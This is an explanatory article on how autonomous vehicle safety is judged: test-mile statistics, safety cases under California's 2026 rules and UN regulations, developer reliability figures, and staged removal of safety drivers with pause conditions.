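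Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation contains no single performance figure. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

US federal policy is the least specific. Vehicles must meet federal equipment standards, and companies must report crashes and safety defects. Covington explains that for nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged manufacturers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, but NHTSA doesn't approve them and they tend to be general. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards for self-driving vehicles. Cannon (2026), in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, reported that the bill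 went to a House subcommittee in February.

| Rules | Number | Competence standard | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Minimum test miles | None | Required |
| United Kingdom (draft principles) | None | Careful and competent driver | Expected through the UN rules |
| United Nations | None | Competent and careful driver | Required |
| US federal | None | None | Voluntary self-assessment |

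### What 50,000 miles can show

After 50,000 miles without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the car fails no more than about once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so a car with this record could still crash 30 times as often as they do. The car's death rate could be more than 5,000 times that of human drivers. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have about a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

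The first phase shows even less, because a safety driver is on board. If the driver misses 5% of hazardous errors, a crash-free record is compatible with one crash every 830 miles once the driver is removed. Only the second phase, with no driver, measures the unsupervised failure rate directly.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for a driverless service to submit data from the past year on crashes, hard braking and immobilized vehicles. The application requirements don't set a maximum for any of these, so they don't require a perfect record.

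The mileage requirement still excludes cars that fail often. A car that fails every 5,000 miles on average would be expected to fail ten times in a phase and would almost certainly fail at least once. Companies also have to spread the miles across the area and conditions they intend to operate in, and they can no longer skip a phase. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the earlier rules did not require companies to move gradually from one permit to the next.

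But 50,000 miles is very little driving. Ten cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would finish in five weeks. A company that later makes certain changes to its service, such as to the automation level or the days of operation, has to drive 25,000 more miles, which can show at best that the failure rate is below about one per 8,300 miles. For heavy vehicles, 500,000 miles can show a rate below about one per 167,000 miles, and up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase may be driven in other states.

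California could not fix this by raising the minimum to a more convincing number. All the companies testing in the state drove a combined total of about 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year. At that pace, they would need 30 years to drive 275 million miles, and those miles would be spread across dozens of different cars.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case can use evidence that a mileage count leaves out. Bloomfield and colleagues describe its parts as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A company might claim that its car will stop safely if the main computer fails. The evidence could be 300 trials in which engineers cut the computer's power and the car stopped safely every time. The company would then have to argue that those trials represent the failures that will happen on the road.

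Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a crash in which the car did not stop. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. The engineers may have cut the power only on dry roads, or the backup computer may share a power supply with the main one. A fleet could drive 50,000 miles without exposing either problem.

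California requires a company's safety case to cover functional safety, which concerns parts that break, and the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise while every part works as designed. Misclassifying a trailer as a sign while the camera is working belongs in the second category. The safety case must also cover AI, cybersecurity and operations. The California DMV says it did not prescribe one standard because no overarching standard exists, so companies have to state which methods they used.

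This makes the safety case more informative than the mileage, but also easier to get wrong. The company that wants the permit writes the safety case, and California asks for a description of how the evidence supports it but does not require all the evidence. The state may consult outside experts, but California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the approach "preserves the self-certification model". Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX was also a structured analysis, and it relied on an assumption about pilots that proved wrong. Having a reviewer with the time and authority to challenge such assumptions probably matters more than the format of the analysis.

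### Figures from developers

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, measures reliability by mean time between failures. In Carrier Management (2024), its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says this figure must be much higher than the human one if drivers may take their eyes off the road, because nobody can then blame the drivers for a crash. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of a later Mobileye paper, gives a lower requirement, that the figure should be at least as good as the human one.

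Neither statement means much without a definition of failure. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the measure as how often accidents or harm occur compared with average human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, matching human drivers would mean 17,500 hours between reported crashes, but 3.1 million hours between deaths.

The definition matters even more when developers compare themselves with rivals. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a talk Shashua gave in January 2025, puts Tesla's mean time between failures at 5 to 10 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 150 to 300 miles. If a failure meant a crash, a heavily used car would crash almost every day, so the figure must refer to something much milder, such as the driver having to take over. The estimate also comes from a competitor,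 and Tesla's software has changed many times since the talk.

Mobileye's paper also requires that the car not take unreasonable risks and that its maker disclose which risks it considers unreasonable. This is useful because an average can hide a fault that the company knows about. For example, a car could have a long average time between crashes and still drive past stopped school buses.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given distances instead of failure rates. In the company's 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, he expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles. In January 2026 he wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Both figures estimate how much driving it may take to improve the software or satisfy regulators, and a fleet could reach 10 billion miles and still crash too often. That distance would be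 large enough to measure even a death rate well, but because most of Tesla's miles have a driver on board, it would be the death rate under supervision.

### Removing the driver in stages

No company can demonstrate an acceptable death rate before it runs cars without drivers. The practical alternative is to remove the driver in steps that limit the harm if the company is wrong about the cars' safety. California's permits include parts of such a procedure, and a fuller version could run as follows.

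The company chooses a few districts and the weather in which the cars will operate, and keeps a driver on board. California requires it to certify that the cars can't drive themselves anywhere else. A small area has fewer kinds of surprise, and the cars meet the same junctions repeatedly. By replaying takeovers, the company can estimate how often its drivers prevent a crash. If they prevent one every few thousand miles, the company should go no further. A good result shows only that the cars aren't obviously unready to operate without a driver.

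Engineers test a car's automatic safe stop by deliberately disabling cameras, computers and brakes, while a driver is still there to help, to see whether the car can reach a safe place. If it succeeds in all of 300 representative trials, it probably fails in no more than 1% of such cases. Switching the software off doesn't count as a safe stop. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the self-driving company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, the software had treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. These tests can show how the car handles faults that it detects, but not what it does when it misreads the road without detecting the error.

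In the remote-help stage, the driver stays in the car but lets remote assistants deal with every problem that isn't dangerous. The company learns how often the cars ask for help, how long they wait and how many assistants it needs. It should also cut the radio link and make many cars call at once, because an average day doesn't test how the service copes with a power cut. California requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the car does if the link fails. Success at this stage shows that stopped cars can get moving again, but it provides little evidence about sudden crashes.

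The company should write down the conditions for pausing before it removes anyone, so that it isn't choosing them while trying to excuse a crash. In the places where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 1.6 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. Suppose the company agrees to stop if its cars have five such crashes within their first million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. A fleet five times as dangerous would have a 90% chance of being stopped, but one three times as dangerous would have about a 50% chance.

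Counting crashes is too slow a way to detect some faults, so certain single events should also stop the service. These include a car moving with a person trapped underneath, or repeating a dangerous error the company thought it had fixed. The conditions should include the evidence required for the cars to return, because a company under commercial pressure may otherwise accept the first plausible explanation.

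Twenty cars with nobody on board, each driving 1,000 miles a week, cover about a million miles in a year. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would be expected to kill 0.1 people in that time, and a thousand such cars would be expected to kill between five and six. The small fleet is the first direct test of the unsupervised failure rate, but a million miles can show only whether moderately serious crashes are much too common. About 1.9 million miles without a crash that deploys an airbag would show, with 95% confidence, that such crashes are no more frequent than among human drivers.

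**A company should expand one change at a time.** If it adds a city, a new vehicle and new software together, it won't know which caused a rise in crashes. Expansion also needs to be reversible. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, California could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. A smaller fleet has fewer crashes, but each car is still as dangerous per mile, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian less than two months later. The 2026 rules let the state limit a fleet's size, area or hours, restrict it to certain weather, or require a person in the car again.

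As a fleet expands, it drives enough miles to measure rarer crashes. A fleet of 1,000 cars would take about 14 weeks to drive the 14 million miles needed to check for serious crashes, but more than five years to drive the 275 million needed to check the death rate. By then the company will have made most of its decisions about expansion without knowing that rate.
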